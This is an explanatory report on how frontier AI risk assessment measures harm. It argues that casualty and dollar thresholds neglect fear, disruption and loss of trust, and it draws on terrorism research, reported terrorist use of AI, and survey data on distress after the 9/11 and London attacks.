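# Fear, disruption and loss of trust as harms in AI risk assessment

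## How AI risk assessment counts harm

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI model could do and how likely that harm is, so that the developer can decide whether to release the model and with what precautions. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, publish documents on how they do this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve such companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of the work concerns misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to hurt others, for instance by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon.

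Companies and legislators can't guard equally against every misuse of AI, so they decide which ones deserve costly precautions by estimating how much harm each could do. They mostly measure that harm in deaths, injuries and financial losses. These measures may neglect other kinds of harm. A misuse that kills few people and destroys little property can still frighten many people, cut them off from services they depend on, or make them distrust what they see and what officials tell them.

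### Likelihood and severity

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes its definition of risk from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity, or how bad the harm is if it happens. Kitchen knives often cut fingers but seldom do worse, while gas boilers rarely explode but can kill a household when they do. Ranking the two by frequency alone would make the knife the greater concern, and ranking them by severity alone would reverse the order.

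For deliberate attacks, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the combination as a product:

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm per success. If burglars in a town try 1,000 houses a year, get into 10 per cent of them, and take goods worth $2,000 each time, the expected harm is $200,000 a year. If a new tool raises their success rate to 15 per cent, the expected harm rises to $300,000, and the tool accounts for the extra $100,000. Anterola and colleagues isolate AI's contribution in the same way, by subtracting the harm without AI from the harm with it.

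Before anyone can use the formula, someone has to choose the unit for *h*, and that choice affects which harms are counted. In dollars, the burglaries cost $200,000, a total that leaves out the distress of householders who now lie awake at night. Real estimates leave out this kind of harm too. For their work on cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from a figure of roughly $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage (the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion). The figure covers direct losses, the cost of responding, and spending on defence. It omits stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to measure, and none of its categories includes victims' anxiety.

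### From threat model to threshold

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and with what result. A shopkeeper has one if she thinks her most likely thief is a teenager who pockets sweets by the door while she serves someone else, and that this costs her a few dollars a day. The term also has an older meaning, which can cause confusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that threat modelling in computer security looks at dangers *to* a system, whereas people who assess AI often mean the dangers that the system poses to everyone else.

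*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind bases its tests on threat models. Researchers first look for plausible ways someone could do severe harm with a model and estimate the damage. They then infer which abilities would be a warning sign and write tasks that require those abilities. These tests are called evaluations. Like a driving test, an evaluation uses a short, observed performance as a stand-in for real use.

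Evaluators often want to know a model's uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could already do. Suppose that 3 out of 20 novice cooks make a decent soufflé with only a cookbook, and 9 out of 20 do so with a cookbook and a chef on the telephone. The chef's uplift is 30 percentage points. Karnofsky (2024) proposes the same design for weapons in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. It compares people who have the model with a control group who have the same resources except the model. Since nobody can run that experiment with a real weapon, he suggests using harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty.

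Uplift depends on what the comparison group can use, and developers choose different baselines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the help that a novice gets on biological and chemical threats with the tools available in 2021. According to Ziosi and colleagues, other developers use human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. They warn that if each new model is acceptable as long as it is only slightly worse than the last, total risk can rise substantially without any single comparison showing it.

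A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says extra safeguards are required. Developers can apply one without predicting a specific harm, just as many countries require a licence and insurance for vehicles that can exceed a set speed without predicting a crash. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Critical is the level above High. In September 2026, with *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

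The remaining term is the severity bar, which is the minimum harm that a framework or law sets for a risk to count. It is usually a number of casualties or a sum of money. An insurance policy that excludes losses under $500 has such a bar, so it pays nothing for a $400 vase, however much the owner loved it.

### Four outcomes

Reports of an attack tend to run its effects together, as "damage" or "chaos". Four of them need separate names.

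Casualties are people killed or physically injured. Distress is fear, anxiety or other psychological suffering, whether or not it amounts to a disorder. Disruption is the interruption of services or routines that people rely on, and its size depends on how many people it affects and for how long. Trust loss is a lasting decline in people's willingness to rely on institutions, warnings or evidence.

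Any of these harms can occur alone, as two invented cases show. The first involves only casualties. A contaminated batch of vitamin pills slightly damages the kidneys of forty people, but none of them notices and no one ever traces the cause. The second involves only distress. Late one evening, the residents of a town receive a false message that someone has poisoned the reservoir. Thousands of parents spend the night in terror, but the taps keep running and nobody falls ill. The water company tests the supply and publishes the results at dawn, and people believe them.

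Disruption can annoy people without frightening them or reducing their trust. For example, card payments might fail across a country for six hours on a Sunday. Shoppers grumble and find cash, then use their cards again on Monday. People can also lose trust gradually, without any disruption or fear. If forged recordings of politicians circulate for a year, readers may slowly stop taking any recording seriously, including a genuine one of a minister taking a bribe, even if newspapers expose each forgery within hours.

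In real events, casualties, fear, disruption and loss of trust usually occur together, and one can cause another. But a casualty count doesn't show how severe the other three are, so an assessor who wants to know has to measure them separately.

### The two-part bar

The commonest severity bar has two parts, one for people and one for money. Write *c* for the casualties of an event and *m* for its cost in dollars. The bar fixes two numbers, *D* and *M*, and the rule is:

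the event counts if *c* ≥ *D* or *m* ≥ *M*

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. Recent laws in California and New York use similar figures. As a worked example, let *D* be 50 casualties and *M* be $1 billion.

Suppose attackers use an AI model to help them knock out the emergency telephone number in a region of three million people for five days. Six patients die because no ambulance comes. Repairs, overtime and lost trade cost $400 million. Nearly everyone spends those days afraid of a fall or a chest pain, and a year later one resident in five still does not rely on the number and plans to drive to hospital.

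| Outcome | In the invented event | Part in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 6 deaths | compared with *D* = 50 |
| Money | $400 million | compared with *M* = $1 billion |
| Distress | about 3 million people | none |
| Disruption | 15 million person-days without the service | only through its cost in money |
| Trust loss | one resident in five | none |

Six is less than 50 and $400 million is less than $1 billion, so the event does not count. That would be true whether thirty people or thirty million had been afraid. In the bar's blind area, where *c* is below *D* and *m* is below *M*, no amount of distress or loss of trust changes the result.

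The size of the area depends on what *m* includes. A longer outage costs more, so a broad definition of cost captures a good part of the disruption. A narrow definition captures less. Anterola and colleagues note that the monetary part of California's law covers property damage, and lost trade does not clearly count as that. Distress counts only if someone assigns it a monetary value. At an invented value of $200 per person, the distress of three million frightened people adds $600 million, bringing the total to exactly $1 billion, which is enough for the event to count, whereas at $199 the total would fall short. The methods for setting such a value are contentious.

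The rule also misses some harm for two reasons unrelated to fear. First, its casualty and damage thresholds are joined by "or" and are never combined, so an event with 45 casualties and $900 million of damage meets neither. Second, the thresholds apply to single incidents, so the rule ignores repetition. If attackers try the telephone attack five times a year and succeed once in five, the formula for expected harm gives one event a year, with six deaths and $400 million in costs. If models raise the number of attempts to fifteen at the same success rate, it gives three events, 18 deaths and $1.2 billion. The yearly cost then exceeds $1 billion, but each incident is still well below the threshold.

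Developers apply a severity threshold to what could happen, before it happens, so it excludes less harm than it seems to. OpenAI's wording covers foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths. An attack on emergency calls that killed six people might have killed sixty in a worse week, and an assessor who took that possibility seriously would count the threat. The threshold entirely excludes misuse whose plausible worst case still kills few people and costs little, such as the false message about the reservoir.

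### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Older industries set limits on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, and gives examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI threshold might require that a new model raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points.

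AI developers seldom do this. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, says capability thresholds are the most common type but acknowledges that capabilities are an indirect proxy for risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0 per cent on stating its risk tolerance in numbers. That developer had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but had not given a probability for any specific risk.

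The main reason is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Aviation regulators have data from decades of flights, but Koessler and colleagues explain that frontier AI has few past incidents and that statistics are a poor guide to the worst outcomes, which are rare. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who would want to misuse them. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a motive to produce low estimates. Test scores are much more reliable than these estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then relying mostly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions.

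Capability thresholds are a sensible response to poor data, but they have drawbacks. Touzet and colleagues object that capabilities are a source of risk and belong among the inputs of a risk estimate; a test score does not measure the amount of harm. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as harm to fundamental rights. Loss of trust seems to be another such risk, since it depends on how the public reacts over months.

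The consequences are less clear-cut for disruption. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do to well-defended systems and mention no death toll. Safeguards that stop a model from helping with such an attack work whether the attack would kill hundreds of people or only cut off telephone service. A threshold set with mass casualties in mind can therefore also protect people from lesser harms. But it does nothing about an ability that is useful only for frightening people, unless someone has judged that outcome severe enough to build a threat model around.

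The gap in what the bars count may be an oversight. Koessler and colleagues suggested that regulators and companies begin with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but warned them not to neglect disinformation and societal disruption just because suitable metrics did not exist yet. The field may have followed the first part of this advice and forgotten the second. The gap may instead be deliberate. Shah and colleagues consider only severe harm because, they argue, society cannot wait to observe such harm before deciding how to prevent it, though they grant that other risks matter too. Or other measures may cover the gap. OpenAI holds that many risks from manipulation are better handled by monitoring a model in use than by testing it before release. The explanation may differ for distress, disruption and loss of trust, and it matters only if these harms are large. Research on terrorism,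 disasters and outages has tried to measure their size.

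## What terrorists want: an audience or a death toll

Anyone who builds a threat model has to decide what the attacker wants, because the goal affects what the attacker needs. Killing thousands of people requires a weapon capable of it, but keeping commuters off the trains may take only a small bomb or a lie that people believe. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in terrorism, where the victims are usually far fewer than the people the attacker hopes to reach.

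### Jenkins's thesis and its revision

Brian Jenkins was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advises the military. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), he thought wide-scale destruction unlikely. He gave the reason in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), in a sentence that became famous: "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead."

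His evidence was partly that terrorists already had explosives that could kill crowds but seldom used them that way. Mass killing might not serve their aims, he argued, and could turn the population against them. Anything nuclear attracted them mainly because the word itself frightened people. A well-publicised hoax could therefore alarm people as much as a real weapon if they could not tell the difference, and a failed attack on a reactor could alarm them almost as much as a successful one. An actual bomb offered surprisingly little, since terrorists would have to keep up the threat for as long as they wanted a government to keep its concessions. Jenkins (1976), in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, had already predicted that minor nuclear incidents and hoaxes would cause inconvenience and political trouble out of proportion to the danger.

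The attacks of the period mostly fit his view. According to Brookings (2016), few killed ten or more people and very few killed a hundred or more, which is one reason the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie became so notorious.

Almost twenty years after Jenkins coined the phrase, his former RAND colleague Bruce Hoffman challenged it, and Jenkins eventually revised it, as Judith Miller recounts in *Catastrophe Update*. In *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), Jenkins observed that the bloodiest incidents killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 11 September 2001. He now wrote that many terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He blamed long and brutal conflicts, the departure of the more squeamish members, and the replacement of political agendas by ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism. He also thought that terrorism had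 become so common that it took a higher body count to make the headlines. Under that last explanation, much of the original thesis still holds, because these attackers killed more people to get an audience.

The revision also rests on the rising death toll of the worst attack in each decade, which is little evidence about ordinary attacks. Jenkins noted that some terrorists still did less than they could. Even jihadists who seemed ready to kill millions argued about whether beheadings were counterproductive. In Jenkins and Lauder's *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (2016), Jenkins still called the threat of nuclear terrorism overblown, while John Lauder, a former American intelligence official, took the opposite side.

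### What the audience is supposed to do

Terrorists seldom seek an audience as their final aim. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), define terrorism as violence against civilians by nonstate actors for political goals. They classified the goals of 42 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. Thirty-one wanted to overthrow a government and nineteen wanted territory; some wanted both. Only four sought a change of policy.

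Such groups are too weak to take what they want by force, so they have to change what other people believe. Kydd and Walter call the groups' violence costly signalling. Anybody can issue a threat, so a threat alone persuades few people. If al-Qaida had announced on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the announcement might have caused concern, but it would have had far less effect than the attacks did. Kydd and Walter distinguish five strategies by whom the terrorists want to persuade and what they want that audience to believe.

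| Strategy | Audience | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The enemy government | It decides that its policy costs too much to continue |
| Intimidation | The population | People obey the terrorists, believing that the government cannot stop them |
| Provocation | The enemy government | It retaliates indiscriminately and drives people to the terrorists' side |
| Spoiling | The enemy in peace talks | It concludes that moderates on the other side are weak or untrustworthy |
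| Outbidding | The terrorists' own public | It supports them over less resolute rivals |

None of these strategies requires a particular number of deaths. A government can decide a policy is not worth keeping because of closed stations and frightened voters as well as deaths. Intimidation works directly through the trust loss described in the previous section, since it depends on people no longer relying on the state for protection. Provocation may well need a bloodier attack, because a government is unlikely to overreact to minor disruption.

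In *What Terrorists Really Want*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2008) rejects strategic accounts of terrorism. He argues that people take part mainly to form close ties with fellow terrorists, and that the political programme matters much less. Chenoweth and other scholars (2009) replied that they welcomed his criticism of the strategic accounts but that he lacked the evidence to reject them. If Abrahms is right, members may choose attacks that their comrades admire, and an analyst who bases predictions on a group's demands will predict the wrong ones. His account seems to fit organised groups better than a man who plots alone with a chatbot.

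### Whether terrorism works

Abrahms's doubts about strategy began with terrorism's poor results. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined how many of their 42 stated policy objectives had been achieved by the 28 groups that the State Department had listed since 2001. He scored generously, counting partial successes as successes and crediting terrorism with every gain, even where something else, such as a peace process, might have produced it. The groups still achieved only three objectives, or 7 per cent. Adding the cases he rated as "limited" successes raised the figure to 17 per cent. He cites a success rate of 34 per cent for economic sanctions, which few people consider a powerful tool.

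Groups that wanted territory succeeded in three cases out of eight, whereas those that wanted to destroy a society or transform its political system failed in all twenty-two. Abrahms thought the choice of target mattered more than the kind of demand. Every group that succeeded, whatever its demand, attacked military and diplomatic targets more often than civilian ones.

Abrahms explains this with a theory from social psychology that people infer what someone wanted from the effects of the action. A boy who sees his mother close a door and notices that the room is quieter concludes that she wanted quiet. In the same way, when attacks kill a country's citizens, terrify its public and shrink its economy, the country concludes that the attackers want to destroy it and sees no point in conceding a province or withdrawing some troops. Abrahms finds this pattern in Russia's response to the apartment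 bombings of 1999, the American response to 11 September, and Israel's response to Palestinian terrorism in the first intifada.

Kydd and Walter, by contrast, had written a few months earlier that "terrorism often works", citing the political scientist Robert Pape's finding that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. Abrahms objected that ten of Pape's eleven campaigns had targeted just three countries, and that Pape counted limited withdrawals as victories even where the group's main demand went unmet. Much of the dispute is thus about what counts as a success. Abrahms's own comparison between types of target also depends on very few cases, because two groups, Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers, account for all three of his successes. His later work addresses some of these problems. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the research,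 reports his 2012 finding that governments are much less likely to make concessions to groups that attack civilians, even after allowing for the strength of both sides and the size of the demands.

Abrahms's 2006 article did not measure whether terrorists gained attention and support, and for risk assessment that omission may be the most important thing about it. He says in a footnote that there is little debate that they often do, and gives the example of Yasser Arafat, whom the United Nations invited to address its General Assembly eighteen months after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli Olympians in Munich. Abrahms's evidence shows that terrorists rarely get what they demand, which is compatible with attacks frightening a great many people. His explanation depends on attacks having such effects, because he argues that the public infers the attackers' motives from them, including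 from mass fear and lost confidence in the government.

Failure does not seem to deter them much either. The groups in his sample had been active since 1978 on average. An assessor would be wrong to conclude that few people will attempt terrorism because it doesn't work.

### Attempts, successes and severity

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write the harm from terrorism as the same product that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks:

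expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Kempkey and colleagues apply it to catastrophic attacks only, but nothing in the arithmetic restricts it to them.

Attackers' aims affect all three factors. More people are willing to attempt something that kills few or nobody than a mass killing. According to Jenkins, terrorists used to hold back from mass killing because of their morals and self-image, the need to hold the group together, and the fear of losing sympathisers or provoking a crackdown. Most of these restraints apply weakly, if at all, to a false alarm. More people are also able to attempt something less deadly. A catastrophic attack requires materials, money and organisation, and Kempkey and colleagues conclude that these requirements have historically held terrorists back more than a lack of knowledge.

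Simple acts should also succeed more often, because less can go wrong. If a plot has six stages, each with a 70 per cent chance of going to plan, the whole plot has about a 12 per cent chance of success. A plot with two such stages has a 49 per cent chance.

Bomb threats can far outnumber physical attacks. Jenkins reports 288 recorded threats or incidents of violence at US nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975. Of these, 240 (83 per cent) were bomb threats, and another 22 were cases of arson, attempted arson or suspected arson. The only known casualty was a night watchman wounded by a fleeing intruder, and no incident endangered the public. These figures are half a century old and come from a single industry, although Jenkins remarked that bomb threats had become commonplace in every business.

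The same count also gives reason not to make too much of hoaxes. Most of the nuclear hoaxes of the time were easy to dismiss, and Kydd and Walter expect people to discount threats that take no effort or risk to make, which they treat as cheap talk. A hoax succeeds only if people believe it, so hoaxes can be attempted very often and rarely succeed. The ease of making one does not determine whether the high number of attempts outweighs the low success rate.

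"Success" also means something different for each kind of harm. If police stop a bomber on his way to a station, he has failed to cause casualties, but if the news keeps passengers away for a week, he has partly succeeded in causing disruption. An assessor who uses one success rate for both harms will underestimate the fear and disruption that failed attacks cause.

Invented numbers show how much a risk assessment depends on the unit of harm. Suppose somebody attempts a mass-casualty attack once every two years, with a 2 per cent chance of success and 2,000 deaths if it succeeds. The expected toll is 20 deaths a year. Suppose also that there are 200 hoaxes a year, that people believe 5 per cent of them, and that each believed hoax frightens 50,000 people for a day. The hoaxes add nothing to the death toll, but they cause 500,000 person-days of fear a year.

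The mass-casualty attack would frighten people too. If it frightened 50 million people for one day, its expected contribution would be 500,000 person-days of fear, the same as the hoaxes. If their fear lasted a month, the figure would be 15 million, thirty times that of the hoaxes. Whether counting fear shifts attention from large attacks to small ones therefore depends on how many people each kind of event frightens and for how long, which researchers have tried to measure.

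Many threat models don't make this comparison because they start from the damage. Jenkins writes that before 2001, American analysts asked what an enemy intended and could do. Afterward, they increasingly began with a weakness, imagined a worst case, and then supplied a terrorist to carry it out. He grants that this is useful for planning a response. But people tend to go from seeing the imagined attack as possible to seeing it as probable and then imminent, and the resulting alarm is what terrorists want. When analysts instead plan an operation as if they were the terrorists, the range of attacks narrows, because some that look frightening on paper prove unattractive or too difficult. Google DeepMind's procedure, which starts with a search for plausible ways to do severe harm, combines parts of both methods. Analysts consider how an attack would work, but only after using severity to limit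 which attacks they consider.

### What attackers have done with AI

Extremists and lone attackers were certainly using AI by late 2026, but it is much less clear how much it had helped them. Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, collects the main cases in *Overlooking the obvious* (2026). In this opinion article for Breaking Defense, he urges AI companies to take conventional attacks as seriously as weapons of mass destruction.

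Brobst writes that Islamic State has circulated a "Guide to AI Tools and Risks" to its supporters and trains people in person. Its members have consulted AI about explosives, but they most often use it to make propaganda. A study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, found that the group used AI in planning attacks and for help with weapons. Brobst also reports that police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. In February 2026, a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before the attack.

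These cases show that terrorists have used AI, but not whether it made them more capable. Kempkey and colleagues, drawing on a survey of the plots and attacks of 2025, find only limited evidence that AI improved the results. They also cite a September 2025 review by the terrorism researcher David Wells, who called terrorists' adoption of generative AI largely ad hoc and experimental. In the public cases he examined, it never gave them an ability that would have been difficult to get elsewhere. European police figures for 2024 show a similar pattern. The attacks were arson, bombings, stabbings and shootings, while generative AI appeared in propaganda and hate speech. Propaganda is the most common use, as one would expect if Jenkins was right that terrorists want an audience more than a death toll.

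The absence of visible uplift in 2025 is weak evidence about later models. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to affect the three factors unequally. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions as a human mentor would, without the risk that the mentor is an informer. This could draw in people who would otherwise not have tried and improve the plans of those who would. In the near term, they rate increases in attempts and in success as "a realistic possibility", and an increase in severity as unlikely, because a plan does not provide the materials or get anyone past a guard. They think the first two increases will become likely, and the third a realistic possibility, as AI agents become able to do more of the work themselves. Their ratings express how confident they are that each factor will rise, but not by how much.

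If they are right, much of AI's early effect would be more attacks of familiar kinds. Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects something similar. His *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) argues that many groups calibrate their violence carefully, and that AI matters to them because it makes unskilled people moderately capable. Some may use even biological attacks to disrupt a society rather than destroy it. Fishman discloses that his company sells safety services to AI developers, which gives him a commercial interest in this concern. Most of the attacks he expects would fall below a severity threshold applied to single incidents, however often they recur.

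Severity could still rise faster than Kempkey and colleagues expect. They cite a December 2025 RAND study, which found that current models could guide users through technical steps in developing biological weapons. An earlier RAND study had found no significant benefit for attack planning. The two studies used different methods and measured different things, but the later result gives developers a reason to keep testing whether their models could help someone build mass-casualty weapons, even if many terrorists would settle for an audience.

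## Fear and distress: what has been measured

When an attacker wants an audience, part of the harm is the fear and distress that audience feels. Psychologists ask people in ordinary times to rate hazards, which helps show what kinds of attack would frighten them most. After an attack, researchers survey the population about sleep, concentration and unwanted memories to learn how many people suffer and for how long.

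### Fear, anxiety, illness and panic

Fear is a response to a danger that seems present, as when a passenger smells smoke in a train tunnel. The heart races, attention narrows and the body gets ready to escape. Anxiety is a response to a danger that may come later, as when a passenger lies awake because she must take the train the next day. Both are normal and usually pass.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is an illness that can follow a threat of death or serious injury, and its symptoms last more than a month. *Trends of Probable Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in New York City* (Galea, Vlahov and colleagues, 2003) reports surveys done after 11 September 2001 that looked for three groups of symptoms: reliving the event, for example in nightmares; avoiding thoughts or feelings about it; and being constantly on edge. A telephone interviewer can't make a diagnosis, so researchers call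 a positive result "probable PTSD". The current American diagnostic manual excludes people who saw the event only on a screen, unless they watched it for their work. Someone far from an attack can therefore suffer badly without meeting the formal definition of PTSD.

"Panic" can mean a panic attack or mass panic. A panic attack happens to one person, who may have a pounding heart, shortness of breath and a feeling of losing control. In mass panic, people in a crowd flee blindly or fight one another to get out. Many people can have panic attacks while the crowd around them leaves calmly.

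Fear can be less common than other forms of distress. In July 2011 a Norwegian extremist killed 77 people with a bomb in Oslo and a gun on the island of Utøya. According to *The day Norway cried*, 40 per cent of Oslo residents felt strong fear that weekend, but 89 per cent felt strong sadness. Elsewhere in Norway the figures were 28 and 87 per cent. An assessor who asked only about fear would have missed most of the distress. But much of that sadness was presumably grief for the dead, which a hoax without deaths would not cause.

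### Which hazards people dread

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, which became the model for research on dread. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon and asked them about thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants who judged risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item they considered twice as risky got 20.

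Participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Some covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Another covered whether people can think about the risk calmly or feel a gut-level dread.

Many of these scales overlap. For example, people who call a hazard new also tend to call it poorly understood. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of related scales and replaces each group with a single score, reduced the nine scales to two factors. Slovic and his colleagues came to call one "dread risk", which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. They called the other "unknown risk", which covers hazards that seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. *Why Do Countries Regulate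 Environmental Health Risks Differently?* notes that some later studies add a third factor for the number of people exposed.

The public's ranking of risks is quite different from a ranking by expected deaths. Cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a repeat of the study, conducted online with Americans in 2013. Although told to consider the risk of dying, participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50. On the dread scale, nuclear power scored 5.3 out of 7 and motor vehicles 2.6.

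The likely reason is that expected deaths leave out much of what people care about. The measure treats a hundred crashes that kill one person each the same as one disaster that kills a hundred, and it ignores whether the victims chose the risk or could have avoided it. The two factors capture these differences. In the 2013 data they explained about 60 per cent of the variation in perceived risk across the thirty items. The factors don't explain every score. Commercial aviation came second on the dread factor, but its risk score was only 34, well below that of cars.

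Fox-Glassman and Weber's ranking of the thirty risks closely matched the 1978 ranking, with a correlation of 0.83, and the same two factors emerged, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the nine scales, up from 21 per cent in 1978. Unexpectedly, participants rated the better-known hazards as riskier. This may be because nothing on the list was really new after 35 years. The study had usable data from only 75 participants, too few for precise comparisons with the original.

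In 1978, people wanted the largest safety improvements for the hazards they thought riskiest, but in 2013 there was no significant relationship between perceived risk and the improvement people wanted. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet on average participants found the current level of risk roughly acceptable. Dread therefore seems to be a good guide to how risky something feels, but a less reliable guide to what the public wants done about it.

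In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic argued that well-intended policies may fail if regulators don't understand how people think about risk. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* describes the Basel Risk Norms, where an assessor can now look up ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination and artificial intelligence. But these ratings are judgements about hazards and don't measure suffering, since a person can give nuclear power the highest possible score for dread and still live next to a power station without distress.

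### How quickly distress fades

Schuster, Stein and colleagues (2001) interviewed 560 adults across the United States by telephone three to five days after 11 September (*A National Survey of Stress Reactions After the September 11*). Ninety per cent had at least one symptom of stress to some degree. Stein, Elliott and colleagues (2004) reached 395 of them again in November (*A National Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Consequences of the September 11*). *Nationwide longitudinal study of psychological responses to September 11* (2002) used web surveys to follow people outside New York for six months, with 933 respondents at two months and 787 at six.

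Galea and colleagues ran three telephone surveys in New York, asking the same questions of a new random sample each time. In London, four bombs exploded on public transport on 7 July 2005. *Enduring consequences of terrorism* (Rubin, Brewin and colleagues, 2007) reports interviews with 1,010 adults there after 11 to 13 days, and with 574 of them again after seven months.

| Survey | Population | What it counted | Earlier result | Later result |
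|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues; Stein and colleagues | US adults | At least one substantial symptom of stress | 44% at 3–5 days | 16% on both occasions, the second at two months |
| *Nationwide longitudinal study of psychological responses to September 11* | US adults outside New York | Symptoms of post-traumatic stress | 17% at two months | 5.8% at six months |
| Galea and colleagues | Manhattan south of 110th Street | Probable PTSD | 7.5% at one month | 0.6% at six months |
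| Rubin and colleagues | London adults | At least one substantial symptom of stress | 31% at 11–13 days | 11% at seven months |

The surveys measured different things, so percentages can't be compared between rows. Within each row, distress fell steeply. The fall in Manhattan is much too large to be due to sampling error. Allowing for that error, the rate was between 5.7 and 9.3 per cent in the first survey and between 0.3 and 0.9 per cent in the last.

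Even a small percentage of a large city's population is a lot of people. In New York City, 1.5 per cent of adults had probable PTSD at six months, or about 91,000 people by Galea and colleagues' estimate. Another 322,000 had some of the symptoms but too few to meet the criteria. If London had about six million adults, 11 per cent would be 660,000 people. The bombs themselves killed 52 people and injured more than 775, according to *Clinically significant avoidance of public transport following the London bombings*.

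The London figure is not very reliable, though. Only about one in ten of the people approached took part in the first survey, and those who dropped out before the second had been more stressed to begin with. The measure was also lenient, because a single symptom was enough to count someone as stressed, and one symptom falls well short of an illness. A critic in *Is London still stressed out about 7/7?* objected that most people have trouble sleeping or concentrating now and then. This is only partly fair, because the survey asked about symptoms caused by the bombings and counted only those that people felt "quite a bit" or "extremely".

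Some figures may also include illness that would have existed anyway. Schlenger, Caddell and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological reactions to terrorist attacks*, estimated that more than half a million people in the New York area may have developed PTSD after the September 11 attacks. HealthDay's *New Yorkers Bore Brunt of PTSD After Sept. 11* (2002) reported that the study found a rate of about 11 per cent there and 4 per cent nationally. The usual rate in the United States is 3.6 per cent over a year, according to *Terrorism and Mental Health*. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attacks added much more PTSD in New York than elsewhere.

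Londoners' sense of danger lasted longer than their symptoms. Among those interviewed twice, the share who thought their own life was in danger from terrorism fell only from 52 to 43 per cent, and the share who expected another attack stayed at 90 per cent. A third of this group said the bombings had changed their view of the world for the worse. Many were still travelling less, and the next section discusses the consequences. An assessor who measured only symptoms would underestimate how long the effects lasted.

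### Who stays ill

Probable PTSD is much more common among people closer to an attack. *Psychological sequelae of the September 11 terrorist attacks in New York City* (2002) found it in 20 per cent of people who lived near the World Trade Center, against 7.5 per cent in the whole area surveyed. Galea and colleagues later asked New Yorkers whether they had met the criteria for probable PTSD at any time since the attacks. The share who had was 37 per cent among people who had been in the World Trade Center complex, 24 per cent among those who lost a job because of the attacks and 14 per cent among those who lost a friend or relative, compared with 7 per cent in the city overall. About a fifth of the people who had developed probable PTSD still had it at six months.

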